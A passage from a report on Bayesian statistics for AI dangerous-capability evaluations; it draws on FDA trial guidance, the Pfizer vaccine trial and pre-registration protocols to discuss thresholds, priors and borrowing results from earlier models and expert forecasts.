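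The definition of success can change afterwards too. In another exploratory analysis, the researchers used Bayesian ordinal regression to compare how far participants progressed through four of the tasks. The probability that AI access helped ranged from 81% to 96% across these tasks. The researchers had recorded 56 people in the AI group as passing one intermediate step in molecular cloning. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) checked participants' notebooks for *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* and counted only 33, because many people had requested both right and wrong materials and then used the wrong ones. Correcting the ordinal analysis would require applying the same rule to both groups, since recoding only the AI group would bias the comparison. An evaluator who wants to use intermediate steps in a decision should define them as carefully as the final endpoint.

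### Lessons for later uplift studies

In personal reflections published by METR, one of the trial's researchers recommends making methods transparent and registering predictions beforehand. The researcher also advises developers to consider in advance which results would trigger safeguards, and gives 15 percentage points as an example of a larger uplift that a future study might find. An increase of that size would be a risk ratio of 3.3 for the core sequence (from 6.6% to 21.6%) but only 1.27 for cell culture (from 55% to 70%). A plan therefore has to specify whether its threshold is a ratio or a difference, and for which task.

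Any such posterior can soon be out of date. Four new frontier AI models came out while the study was running, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the consequential mistakes that mid-2025 models made. The upper limit of 2.62 is therefore not a safe limit for newer models. In its post, METR proposes running randomised studies perhaps twice a year to check the faster benchmark tests.

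No later uplift study appears to have made a hierarchical Bayesian analysis its primary one. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), a large study published the same month, tested novices on eight sets of computer-based biology tasks. Its main result was an odds ratio of 4.16 (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Zhang and colleagues describe this as being 4.16 times more accurate, but their adjusted accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, a risk ratio of about 3.4. With a threshold of a fourfold increase, confusing the odds ratio with the risk ratio could change the decision.

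## Analysis plans fixed in advance in medicine and in AI evaluation

The biology researchers registered a simple test and turned to a hierarchical Bayesian analysis only after few participants had succeeded. In medicine, some companies register a Bayesian analysis before the trial. They first agree with the regulator on the prior and on the posterior probability that will count as success, so their trials are the closest precedent for fixing the analysis of a capability evaluation in advance.

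### The FDA's draft guidance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* as a draft in January 2026. It sets out what the agency expects when a trial's main conclusion depends on a Bayesian analysis. Its recommendations are not binding, and it was still a draft in October, when CITI Program's *Navigating the FDA Bayesian Draft Guidance* advertised an FDA event about it.

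The success criterion usually takes the form Pr(*d* > *a*) > *c*, where *d* is the size of the treatment's effect, *a* is the smallest effect that counts as a benefit, and *c* is the threshold the posterior probability must exceed. This is the exceedance rule described earlier, with *a* in place of the capability threshold τ. The company has to justify *a* and *c*, and if it wants to look at the results early, it has to state a criterion for each look.

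The company must also specify the prior in full and explain its influence on the result. The FDA expects less justification for a prior that expresses general uncertainty than for one that uses outside evidence. But it warns that even a vague prior can strongly affect the estimate of a quantity when the data contain little information about it, and cites Gelman's 2006 paper on the spread between groups.

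Before the trial, the company simulates how often the plan would lead to right and wrong conclusions. The FDA distinguishes the analysis prior, which is used in the planned calculation, from the design prior, which generates the true effects in the simulation. In an AI evaluation, for example, the analysis prior might be centred on a success rate of 20%, and the design prior might generate only AI models with true rates above 50%. The simulation would show how often the plan misses a model that is stronger than the evaluator expected. The FDA recommends trying several design priors, including pessimistic ones.

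Drug companies welcomed the FDA's draft guidance on Bayesian methods but objected to its documentation requirements. Al-Faruque (2026), in *Industry asks FDA to affirm Bayesian methods guidance applies broadly to drugs*, reports that the lobby group PhRMA thought these requirements could discourage the use of non-informative priors, which it said need less justification and checking. That argument is weaker for small AI evaluations, where a uniform prior can noticeably change the estimate and so also needs to be justified.

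### When the FDA expects control of false positives

In a conventional trial, the chance that a drug that does not work will pass, called the type I error rate, must be at most 2.5%. The FDA considers the same limit suitable for some Bayesian trials, mainly those with a non-informative prior and those that use Bayesian calculations only to adapt the design as results arrive. The company usually sets *a* to zero and then finds the value of *c* that keeps the error rate within the limit, by simulation if necessary.

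If the prior summarises real evidence from outside the trial, the company and the FDA can agree not to calibrate to this limit. They can then interpret the posterior directly. If the probability that the drug works is 0.98, they have to decide whether a 2% probability that it does not is low enough for the disease. They can also derive the cutoff from how serious each of the two errors would be, using the formula *F*/(*F* + *M*) given earlier.

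The type I error rate is the probability that an ineffective drug passes its trial, whereas the posterior gives the probability that a drug works given its trial result. Suppose 100 of 1,000 drugs work, and 80% of those pass their trials, as do 2.5% of the rest. Then 80 effective drugs and about 22 ineffective ones would pass, so about 22% of the positive results would be wrong. If 500 of the drugs worked, only about 3% of the positive results would be wrong, although the type I error rate would be the same.

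In *FDA Draft Guidance for the Use of Bayesian Methods in Clinical Trials*, a commentary for the medical journal JAMA, Gelman, van Zwet and Więcek call the change for informative priors a major break from the past. They read the draft as still requiring type I error control when the prior is non-informative, but the FDA writes only that calibration "may be useful" in such designs. According to Al-Faruque, the industry group BIO asked the agency to specify when calibration is expected and when it is optional. Ji (2026) writes in *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials* that the exact effect of tying a Bayesian rule to a frequentist error rate is unclear.

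An AI evaluator who copied the 2.5% limit would be limiting false alarms, when the error that needs limiting is the failure to detect a capability. Suppose the capability threshold is 25%, the evaluator runs 20 trials with a uniform prior, and the developer acts only if the AI model appears above the threshold. To keep false alarms at or below 2.5% for a model exactly at the threshold, the plan has to require at least 10 successes, which corresponds to an exceedance probability of 0.99. If a model's true success rate were 40%, the plan would fail to flag it 76% of the time.

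In medicine, a drug stays off the market until the company shows that it works. The equivalent for AI is to assume that a model has crossed the threshold until its developer shows that it has not. With the same 20 trials, the developer could clear the model only after 0 or 1 successes, and a model exactly at the threshold would have a 2.4% chance of being cleared by mistake. However, a model with a true rate of 10% would pass only 39% of the time. With 60 trials, the limit would rise to 8 successes and that model would pass 86% of the time, which would give developers a reason to pay for more trials if they wanted fewer needless delays.

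### Borrowing results from earlier trials

An informative prior lets a company use evidence it already has. The maker of Rebyota, a treatment for recurrent *C. difficile* infection, included results from a mid-stage trial in the primary analysis of its final trial, and the FDA approved the product in 2022. Another company, studying a drug for a rare childhood epilepsy, proposed a hierarchical model that would draw on trials of the same drug in other types of epilepsy.

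The FDA uses children's medicines to illustrate the danger of giving a prior too much weight. If a company used all its adult results at full weight as the prior for a trial in children, the adult evidence alone would often meet the success criterion, and the children's results could make hardly any difference.

The same thing can happen with successive versions of an AI model. Suppose an earlier version solved 5 of 100 tasks and the new version solves 10 of 20. With a uniform prior and only the new results, the probability that the new version's success rate exceeds 25% is 0.99. If the evaluator adds the old results at full weight, the probability falls to 0.0005. The evaluator would then clear a model that solved half its tasks, because the 100 old trials outweigh the 20 new ones.

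The FDA therefore asks companies to simulate prior-data conflict, in which the results are very different from what the prior predicts. It also asks for the prior's effective sample size, the number of patients whose results would carry as much information as the prior. In the example, the old results would count as about 100 trials, five times as many as the new test, so a reviewer could see the problem before the test began. Companies often discount old data for this reason, using methods described in the next section.

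The choice of sources can also bias a prior. Companies have to set the rules for including studies before they search for them, consider evidence against the drug, and list any source they left out with the reason. The FDA adds that it can help to choose the borrowing method before seeing the results that will be borrowed. AI evaluators can rarely do that, because they usually know how the previous version of a model scored.

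*Dangers of Bayesian analyses and how to address them* (Oke, 2026), a response to the FDA's support for Bayesian methods, recommends a stronger safeguard. It proposes publishing a reference analysis without informative priors, so that the Bayesian analysis supplements the conventional one instead of replacing it. For the new AI model, readers would see 0.99 beside 0.0005 and ask what justified such a large difference.

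### The Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine trial

The 2020 trial of Pfizer and BioNTech's Covid-19 vaccine is a well-known example of a Bayesian primary analysis with a fixed cutoff. About 43,500 people received either the vaccine or a placebo, and the researchers counted how many in each group fell ill with Covid-19 (Polack, Thomas et al., 2020, *Safety and Efficacy of the BNT162b2 mRNA Covid-19 Vaccine*).

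Vaccine efficacy, VE, is the percentage by which a vaccine reduces the risk of illness. If the two groups are equally large and followed for equally long, the share of cases that occur in the vaccine group, *θ*, should be

*θ* = (1 − VE) / (2 − VE).

A vaccine with no effect gives a share of 0.5, and an efficacy of 30% gives 0.7/1.7, or about 0.41. Analyzing the trial then means estimating one proportion from a count, as in the problem described at the start, except that a low proportion is now the good result.

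The protocol gave *θ* a Beta(0.700102, 1) prior, whose mean of 0.41 corresponded to an efficacy of 30%. The prior had the weight of only 1.7 cases and was wide, with a central 95% interval running from an efficacy of over 99% to a 27-fold increase in the risk of illness. It gave a probability of about 0.54 that efficacy was above 30%.

The vaccine would succeed if the posterior probability that its efficacy exceeded 30% was above 0.995 at any early look or above 0.986 at the final analysis. The companies had calibrated these cutoffs to keep the overall type I error rate within 2.5%. The 30% threshold came from the FDA, which had already published it as the minimum for the lower end of the efficacy interval in Covid-19 vaccine trials.

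| Analysis | Total cases | Required probability | Most cases allowed in the vaccine group |
|---|---|---|---|
| First look | 32 | above 0.995 | 6 |
| Second look | 62 | above 0.995 | 15 |
| Third look | 92 | above 0.995 | 25 |
| Fourth look | 120 | above 0.995 | 35 |
| Final | 164 | above 0.986 | 53 |

The last column follows from the prior and the cutoffs, so anyone could have checked the decision by counting cases. The companies departed from the schedule by dropping the interim analysis planned for 32 cases, after discussions with the FDA, and there were 94 cases by the time they ran their first one.

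At the final analysis, there were 8 cases in the vaccine group and 162 in the placebo group among people with no sign of earlier infection. The estimated efficacy was 95.0% (95% credible interval 90.3% to 97.6%), and the probability that it exceeded 30% was above 0.9999. The prior had almost no influence. A sceptical prior centred on 30% efficacy, with the weight of 100 cases, would have lowered the estimated efficacy to about 78% but still left the probability above 0.9999.

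The trial shows that a regulator and a company can agree on a Bayesian rule and keep to it under great public pressure. It is weaker evidence about difficult cases, because a result this clear would have passed under any reasonable analysis. Its analysis also used a single proportion and no pooling.

REMAP-CAP, an international trial of treatments for severe pneumonia, is closer to the proposal for AI. Its statistical model nests hospitals within countries. The investigators can add or drop treatments as the trial continues, but they fix the cutoffs for each comparison in advance. For two arthritis drugs given to critically ill Covid-19 patients, they would declare a drug effective if the posterior probability of a benefit was above 0.99.

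*Interleukin-6 Receptor Antagonists in Critically Ill Patients with Covid-19* (Gordon, Mouncey and colleagues, 2021) reported a probability above 0.999 that tocilizumab was superior to control, and a probability of 0.995 for sarilumab, which only 48 patients had received. A small group can therefore meet a strict cutoff if the effect is large, though the result then depends more on the statistical model.

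### What AI evaluators register

AI has no equivalent of the FDA's guidance, but researchers have proposed registering evaluations. The most detailed proposal, *PREP-Eval* by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, is a protocol that divides an evaluation into six phases: goals, design, project plan, data collection, analysis, and conclusions. By the end of the third phase, before the main data collection, the evaluators submit their plan to a repository that records the date.

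The registered plan covers the purpose of the evaluation, what it measures, the methods and the reasons for choosing them, how the data will be analysed, and the resources needed. Evaluators name the "estimator", the main result the evaluation will produce, such as a benchmark score, an estimate of risk, or a statistical model that predicts performance on new tasks. They also define success, including how much uncertainty they will accept. The registration can be private, which matters for tests of dangerous skills because publishing the tasks could help attackers or spoil the test.

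Evaluators may depart from the plan, but they must document and explain every deviation in the final report, which they file with the original registration. Carro and colleagues expect plans to change and want readers to see the changes.

In the protocol's analysis phase, evaluators first explore the data for unexpected patterns and may adjust the analysis plan before carrying it out. This flexibility is a problem for a safety decision because evaluators could switch statistical models after the first gave an unwelcome answer. The final report would disclose the switch, but the protocol doesn't prevent it or specify which analysis should then determine the decision.

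The protocol's list of tasks does not mention priors. An evaluator could include them under the analysis specification, but one who followed the list exactly could register "a hierarchical Bayesian model" and choose the prior on the spread later. In the five-family example, the strong family's exceedance probability ranged from 0.39 to 0.66 depending only on that choice.

Carro and colleagues illustrate the protocol with five existing studies, which they rewrote in its format, and one hypothetical case. These cases show that the format can describe many kinds of evaluation, but not whether registering a plan beforehand would have changed any results. Carro and colleagues also cite a 2024 statement by the UK AI Security Institute that it uses pre-registration to speed up its evaluations while maintaining their quality.

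Evaluators particularly need to register their plan for elicitation, the work of finding the prompts and tools that bring out an AI model's best performance. An evaluator who tries 20 set-ups on the final tasks and reports the best result will overstate the success rate, and one who stops after the first set-up will probably understate it. Carro and colleagues suggest separating the tests used during development from those used on the final AI model. Evaluators could do the same for elicitation by tuning the set-up on practice tasks and freezing it before they run the registered ones.

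Luettgau and colleagues built the UK institute's HiBayES software to read logs from Inspect, the institute's evaluation tool, and to store successive versions of the data, code, fitted statistical models, diagnostics and results. An auditor with access to these files could rerun the analysis and see what changed between versions. The software is meant for repeated evaluations, which suits a developer that tests a new AI model every few weeks.

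A version history held by the evaluator is weaker evidence than a registration, because whoever controls the files can usually rewrite the history or run a trial analysis somewhere else first. Evaluators can partly solve this by depositing a copy of the plan with an outside body. If the tasks must stay secret, they can deposit a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the files. Changing even one character in a task would produce a different hash, so outsiders could later confirm that the tasks were the registered ones without seeing them in advance.

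### What a plan for a hierarchical evaluation would contain

The FDA's list of required documents is a good starting point for a capability evaluation. The example below is for an AI model tested on five families of cyberattack tasks.

| Part of the plan | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Target quantity | The success rate in each family, for new tasks of the same kind |
| Threshold and cutoff | τ = 0.5; the developer acts if any family's exceedance probability reaches 0.1, because it judges a miss nine times as costly as a false alarm |
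| Tasks | Ten listed tasks per family, one attempt each, with fixed prompts, tools and computing budget |
| Exclusions | Rerun an attempt only if the log shows a fault in the test environment; the person who checks the logs cannot see the scores |
| Equations | Binomial results, with the families' logits drawn from Normal(*μ*, *σ*²) |
| Priors | *μ* ~ Normal(−1.4, 1²) and *σ* ~ HalfNormal(1), with reasons |
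| Convergence checks | Four chains that agree closely, with at least 400 effective draws for each quantity |
| Failed fit | Rerun once with longer chains, then analyse each family separately with a uniform prior |
| Sensitivity analyses | Scales of 0.5 and 2 for the prior on *σ*, and no pooling |
| Deviations | Dated amendments before anyone sees a score; afterwards, additional analyses only |

Evaluators should justify the priors in terms of success rates, because few people can judge a number on the logit scale. The prior on *μ* is centred on a success rate of about 20% and has a 95% range from 3% to 64%. An evaluator might justify the centre by the previous version's results and the width by how much new versions usually improve.

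The FDA asks for a description of any "induced" prior, meaning the prior on one quantity that follows from a prior on another. A Normal(0, 10²) prior on a logit, for instance, implies a 65% probability that the success rate is either below 1% or above 99%. Few evaluators would believe this, even though the prior looks cautious because it is wide.

In the example, the two priors together give each family a probability of about 0.14 of having a success rate above 0.5. This is higher than the cutoff of 0.1, so the burden of proof is on the developer, as in medicine, and it has to treat the threshold as crossed until test results bring the probability down. An evaluator should calculate this prior probability before registering the plan and state whether it is intended.

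The convergence checks are necessary because the software only approximates the posterior. Each chain of draws starts from a different place, and if the chains settle on different answers, at least one of them is wrong. Analysts usually check for this with R-hat, a statistic that compares the variation between chains with the variation within them. It should be very close to 1, and a common upper limit is 1.01. Successive draws resemble each other, so 4,000 draws may contain only as much information as 400 independent ones, in which case the number of effective draws is 400.

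Hierarchical models with few groups often fail such checks, because the chains have trouble exploring values of *σ* close to zero. The FDA expects companies to explain in the plan how they will handle this. A vague plan would let an evaluator try different settings until both the checks and the result were satisfactory. In the example, the fallback has an exact formula, so it cannot fail to converge. It is also stricter, so the developer gains nothing from a failed fit. With *c* at 0.1, the fallback flags a family at 3 successes in 10, whereas the fixed pooled prior used earlier needed 5.

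FDA reviewers can weigh a sensitivity analysis that disagrees with the main result. An AI developer usually has no such reviewer, so the plan needs a rule for such disagreements. The rule could require action if any of the listed analyses reaches the cutoff, or it could require more trials. The evaluator should include the chosen rule in the simulations beforehand, because the first option raises the number of false alarms. For example, if the list includes an analysis without pooling, any family with 3 successes in 10 would trigger action.

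The section on deviations is the hardest part of an analysis plan to write. Gelman and colleagues want success criteria agreed in advance, but they also think analysts should examine the prior and the statistical model when the data arrive and may have to revise either one. They are right that a registered analysis can turn out to be plainly wrong. With GAIA's all-or-nothing tasks, for example, an evaluator who had registered a binomial model with one success rate per family would have had to either use a bad analysis or deviate from the plan.

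One solution is to require the developer to act if either the planned analysis or a revised one crosses the cutoff. This prevents the developer from escaping a result by changing the method, but it causes more false alarms. An outside reviewer with the power to approve exceptions could reduce these false alarms.

### Where the comparison with medicine fails

A drug stays the same while researchers test it. The vaccine trial enrolled its first participants in late July 2020 and had its final efficacy data 16 weeks later, in mid-November, and people later received the same vaccine. An AI developer may replace a model several times in that period. OpenAI released Astra less than four weeks after first warning about it. The FDA wants companies to submit a plan early enough for it to respond before the trial starts, but a separate review of that kind for every AI model would often take longer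 than the evaluation itself.

Evaluators could instead register one plan for a series of AI models. The equations, the cutoff and the method for setting the priors would stay fixed, and each new evaluation would add only its task list and the latest results from earlier evaluations. Any improvement to the plan would apply only from the next AI model onwards, so evaluators could not change the method for an AI model whose scores they already know. They would still have to decide which changes to an AI model are large enough to require a new test, a question that seldom arises with vaccines.

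Hacking tasks can also leak or become too easy, whereas a case of Covid-19 counts as the same outcome in every vaccine trial. Evaluators can prepare for this by keeping a secret reserve of tasks and stating in the plan when they will use it, such as when the previous version of the model solved more than 90% of the current set. The new tasks may be harder or easier than the old ones, though, so τ may no longer mean the same thing. Running an older AI model on both sets would help measure the difference.

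Drug companies and AI developers both have a conflict of interest when they test their own products, but drug companies give outsiders more access. In the vaccine trial, an independent committee saw the unblinded results at the early look. The FDA also expects to receive enough code and detail to reproduce a Bayesian analysis, including the random seeds. An AI developer, by contrast, can decide which version of its model outsiders test, for how long, and what they may publish. A registered plan is of limited use if outsiders cannot confirm that the model they tested is the one the developer released, or that the developer did not run the same tests privately first.

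The most important difference is that nobody has to approve an AI evaluation plan. As Carro and colleagues note, most countries require clinical trials' methods and analysis plans to be registered and approved in advance. An AI developer could follow PREP-Eval fully and still register a cutoff as lax as 0.95. Registration would make that choice visible, but no authority could reject it.

Gelman and colleagues cite a survey of 912 FDA applications which found that the agency did not consistently refer to its earlier reasoning, and that it approved some applications on a second review because it had reinterpreted the same evidence. The FDA can require a company to fix its analysis rule in advance while still using judgement to make the final decision. An AI developer that registered an exceedance rule and promised to follow it would be binding itself more strictly than the FDA does, but it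 could also withdraw that commitment.

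## Where the priors could come from

Outsiders can judge a plan's priors only if they know where those priors came from. Suppose a developer sets a capability threshold τ of 0.2 and a cutoff *c* of 0.1. Its previous AI model succeeded in 1 of 38 trials on a family of hacking tasks, and its new version succeeds in 2 of 20. With a uniform prior and only the new results, the exceedance probability is 0.18, so the developer acts. If the evaluator adds the old results at full weight, the probability is 0.001 and the developer does not act. The decision therefore depends on the prior, which the evaluator has to choose before running the 20 trials.

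### Weak default priors

The easiest choice is a default prior that rules out very little and that every evaluator uses. A developer cannot tailor such a prior to the result it wants. *A weakly informative default prior distribution for logistic and other regression models* (2009) explains how to choose one for the effect of a single input, such as giving an AI model a debugger. Such an input rarely moves the probability of success from 0.01 to 0.99, a change of about 9 on the logit scale, so the recommended prior makes changes as large as 10 improbable. It is a Student-t distribution, one of the heavy-tailed distributions described earlier.

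A default prior leaves out what evaluators already know, and it may put more probability on one side of the threshold. When τ is 0.2, a uniform prior gives an exceedance probability of 0.8 before any testing. An AI model would have to fail ten times in a row to bring this probability below 0.1.

A prior can also look weak on one scale and be very strong on another. Evaluators can detect this with a prior predictive check. They draw a success rate from the prior, simulate the evaluation's results at that rate, and repeat this thousands of times. They then compare the simulated results with the range, set beforehand, where they expect most results to fall. *Toward a principled Bayesian workflow in cognitive science* (2019) traces the idea to the "device of imaginary results" that the statistician I. J. Good suggested in 1950. The check uses no real results, so, as *Bayesian Workflow* (2020)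 points out, analysts can revise a statistical model this way without using their data twice.

Here is what four priors imply for ten independent trials with a common success rate:

| Prior | Chance that the success rate is below 1% or above 99% | Chance of 0 or 10 successes in 10 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Normal(0, 1000²) on the logit | over 99% | over 99% |
| Normal(0, 10²) on the logit | 65% | 78% |
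| Normal(0, 1.5²) on the logit | 0.2% | 14% |
| Uniform on the success rate | 2% | 18% |

The two widest priors imply that an AI model will almost always pass everything or fail everything. A logit of 10 is a success rate of 99.995%, so a very wide bell curve on the logit scale puts most of its probability where success or failure is nearly certain. That can be realistic for a single task, as the GAIA results showed, but seldom for the average over a task family.

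Such priors distort estimates most in small samples. *Logistic regression models* (2025) reports simulations with a true intercept of −0.5 and a true slope of 0.3. With 15 observations, a Normal(0, 1000²) prior gave an average slope estimate of 0.61, about twice the true value. A prior chosen for the success probabilities it implied gave an average of 0.28. The gap narrowed as the samples grew.

*Statistical Reasoning* (2018) describes a way to choose a prior in which the analyst states limits that each success probability will almost certainly fall within, then finds a normal prior on the logit scale that matches them. For example, an evaluator could state that the success rate on the hardest tasks is almost certainly below 60%, which reviewers could dispute without knowing what a logit is.

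### Results from earlier AI models

Results from earlier versions provide evidence that a default prior leaves out. Luettgau and colleagues suggest that evaluators could store each posterior, privately or publicly, and use it as the prior for the next evaluation. Using the posterior without discounting it is equivalent to adding the old results to the new data at full weight, which is how the new version in the example got its exceedance probability of 0.001.

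The power prior discounts old results by raising their likelihood to the power *a*, so each old trial counts as a fraction *a* of a new one. For success-or-failure data, the evaluator multiplies the old counts by *a* before adding them to a beta prior. With *a* at 0.5, the predecessor's 1 success and 37 failures turn Beta(1, 1) into Beta(1.5, 19.5). After the new version's 2 successes in 20 trials, the exceedance probability is 0.02.

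Choosing *a* is the hard part, and *Challenges of using external data in clinical trials* calls this the main criticism of the method. Reznik (2026), in *The Optimal Discounting Parameter of the Power Prior under Predictive Log-Loss*, derives a formula for the value that best predicts the new results. For a single success rate it is

*a* = 1 / (2*ND* + 1),

where *N* is the number of old trials and *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the new success rate is from the old one. If the true rate rose from 5% to 10%, the 38 old trials should count as about 17. If it rose to 30%, they should count as about 2, and even a million old trials should count as no more than 2.5.

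An evaluator doesn't know *D*, the size of the improvement, before running the test meant to measure it, but could estimate it from how much success rates changed between previous versions. A rough estimate is enough, because doubling *a* from its best value reduces accuracy only slightly. Reznik also shows that discounting all the old results predicts better than using a subset of the same effective size at full weight. Using all the results also removes the temptation to pick a convenient subset. But the formula minimises prediction error without accounting for the consequences of a wrong decision, so a developer that worries more about misses than false alarms has reason to choose a smaller *a*.

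The larger problem is that a fixed fraction stays the same however badly the old and new results disagree. If the new version had succeeded in 6 of 20 trials, giving the old results half weight would produce an exceedance probability of 0.36, compared with 0.89 from the new results alone.

### Mixtures that let go of old results

Schmidli, Gsteiger and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Meta-Analytic-Predictive Priors in Clinical Trials with Historical Control Information*, proposed a prior that adjusts to such conflicts by combining a prior based on old results with a vague one in a weighted mixture. *Including historical control data in simultaneous inference for pre-clinical multi-arm studies* (2026) interprets the two parts as competing models, one that borrows from the old results and one that ignores them, and the starting weight on the vague part as scepticism about the old data. The mixture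 described earlier for unusual task families uses the same idea.

In the example, the predecessor's results and a uniform prior give Beta(2, 38), and the vague part is Beta(1, 1). The evaluator gives each a weight of 0.5. Two successes in 20 have a probability of 15.5% under Beta(2, 38) and 4.8% under Beta(1, 1), so the weight on the old results rises to 15.5/(15.5 + 4.8), or 0.76. The exceedance probability is 0.001 under Beta(2, 38) and 0.18 under Beta(1, 1). The weighted average is 0.76 × 0.001 + 0.24 × 0.18, or about 0.04, so the developer does not act.

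Six successes in 20 would have a probability of 0.3% under Beta(2, 38) and 4.8% under Beta(1, 1). The weight on the old results would therefore fall to about 0.06, and the exceedance probability would be 0.06 × 0.07 + 0.94 × 0.89 ≈ 0.84.

| Use of the old results | Exceedance probability after 2 of 20 | After 6 of 20 | Successes needed for action at *c* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignored | 0.18 | 0.89 | 2 |
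| Equal mixture | 0.04 | 0.84 | 3 |
| Full weight | 0.001 | 0.07 | 7 |

The mixture borrows when the versions look alike and mostly stops borrowing when they differ. It has an exact formula, so an evaluator can write it into the plan. NIBR's *Robust borrowing in the meta-analytic combined approach*, part of a guide from the drug company Novartis, lists exact pre-specification as one reason to use mixtures.

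The starting weight remains a judgement. After 2 successes in 20, a starting weight of 0.9 on the old results would give an exceedance probability of 0.007, and a weight of 0.1 would give 0.13, which is enough to trigger action. Reviewers can usefully ask how far a prior has to move before the decision changes, as the next section explains.

The vague part of the prior also needs a prior predictive check. If the evaluator had used Normal(0, 1000²) on the logit instead of Beta(1, 1), the old results would keep 97% of the weight even after 6 successes in 20. That prior puts almost all its probability on success rates near 0 or 1, so it gives 6 successes in 20 an even lower probability than the predecessor's results do. The exceedance probability would be just under 0.10, so the developer would not act even though the AI model had solved 30% of its tasks.

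When several earlier data sets exist, a hierarchical model can use the differences between them to determine how much to discount them. *On fixed and uncertain mixture prior weights* (2023) describes a trial of the drug secukinumab whose designers had placebo results from 179 patients in eight earlier trials. Their hierarchical analysis gave a Beta(11, 32) prior, which has the weight of 43 patients. One of the six new placebo patients responded, roughly in line with the prior. Had four responded (67%), this prior without a vague component would have given an estimate of 31%, with a 95% interval of 19% to 44%, which excludes the observed rate.

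New AI models usually do better than old ones, whereas placebo groups have no particular reason to improve from one trial to the next. An evaluator who bases a prior on earlier models' results should therefore either build in a trend, as discussed earlier, or give the vague part of the prior more weight than a medical statistician would. The old results may also be too low because earlier evaluators used worse prompts or tools.

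### Asking experts and forecasters

Old results cannot show how much a new training method has helped, but people who know about the method may have a view of how much it has. Conventional studies already depend on such judgements. Ji notes that sample-size calculations use assumed success rates without representing how uncertain those rates are. For instance, the Active Site researchers planned their trial around completion rates that turned out to be far too high.

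Structured elicitation turns experts' judgements into distributions by a fixed procedure. In the Sheffield framework, developed by Anthony O'Hagan and Jeremy Oakley, a facilitator gives the experts the same summary of the evidence. Each expert privately writes down a plausible range, a median and quartiles, and the facilitator fits a distribution to the answers. The experts then discuss their differences and agree on the distribution that a rational, impartial observer would hold after listening to them. The discussion can bring out facts that only one expert knew, but a confident speaker can sway the group.

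Roger Cooke's method weights experts by their performance on a test instead of asking them to agree. The test consists of questions whose answers the analyst already knows, and the experts usually give a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile for each. Experts get more weight if the truth falls within their ranges about as often as it should and if those ranges are narrow. Those who do badly may get no weight. An AI evaluator could use recent evaluation results as the test questions, provided the experts had not seen them. With only about ten questions, luck will partly determine the weights.

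Experts find it easier to judge things they could observe, so evaluators should ask them how many of 20 listed tasks the new AI model will solve rather than what the mean of a logit is.

The Forecasting Research Institute tested judgements of this kind on the Active Site trial. Before the results were known, Parry and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists how many novices would complete all three core tasks.

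| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters' median | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists' median | 30% | 40% |
| Median of all 77 | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the other two groups. All three groups expected AI access to help, and the people who knew most about viruses were furthest off. This is only weak evidence for weighting forecasts by past accuracy rather than credentials, because the groups were small, Parry and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between them in any of their tests, and there was only one trial.

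Three months later, 65 of the 77 answered again, now knowing the results. They expected 7% of the AI group to succeed if researchers repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. They also estimated the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that would kill at least 100,000 people or do $1 trillion of damage. The median for all 77 had been 0.3% in the first survey. When asked to imagine a repeat in which 25% succeeded with AI and 5% without, they gave 0.7%. Answers like these could help a developer estimate both the prior and the harm from missing a capability.

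### Turning forecasts into a prior

A median gives the centre of a prior but not its weight, which is the number of participants the prior counts as. Suppose an evaluator had centred a prior on the forecasters' 27% for the AI group. If the prior counted as ten participants, the trial's 4 successes among 77 people would have brought the estimate down to 7.7%. If it counted as 100, the estimate would have been 17.5%, more than three times the observed rate.

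The spread between forecasts is an unreliable guide to how much weight a prior should have, because it shows how closely the forecasters' central estimates agreed, not how uncertain each forecaster was. For a 2026 repeat, the middle half of the forecasts for the AI group ran from 6% to 7.5%. Treating those figures as the quartiles of a prior would make the prior worth about 500 participants, over six times as many as the AI group had. The forecasters had also just seen the same trial result and one another's answers, so their agreement is not independent evidence.

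A better procedure is to ask each forecaster for a median and a 90% range, fit a beta distribution to each answer, and average the distributions using weights fixed beforehand. Because the average is a mixture, updating on the results shifts weight towards the forecasters who predicted them best. For example, an equal mixture could combine a prior centred on the superforecasters' 16% with one centred on the virologists' 40%, each as informative as data from ten participants. After 4 successes among 77 participants, the weight on the virologists' prior would fall from 50% to 3%.

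### Have forecasters expected too little of AI?

If forecasters are usually wrong in one direction, an evaluator could correct for it. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares forecasts with 18 months of progress and finds that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI the most. AI researchers did better but also underestimated it. The median respondent in a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 researchers expected AI to take until about 2054 to solve a mathematical problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one of those in September 2026, and that by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

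Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports smaller errors in forecasts for the end of 2025. The median forecast was almost exactly right on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, but 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, a test of hacking skill. The Cybench result matters more for evaluations of dangerous capabilities.

Converting the errors to the logit scale makes them comparable. A positive error means that the result was higher than the forecast.

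| Forecast | Predicted | Result | Error in logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, end of 2025 (median) | 40% | 40.7% | 0.0 |
| OSWorld, a computer-use test, end of 2025 (median) | 60% | 72.6% | +0.6 |
| Cybench, end of 2025 (median) | 62% | 82% | +1.0 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, end of 2026 (Todd) | 23% | 53% a year early | +1.3 |
| FrontierMath, end of 2026 (Todd) | 32% | 94% by September | +3.5 |
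| Active Site, internet only (median) | 12% | 6.6% | −0.7 |
| Active Site, internet and AI (median) | 27% | 5.2% | −1.9 |

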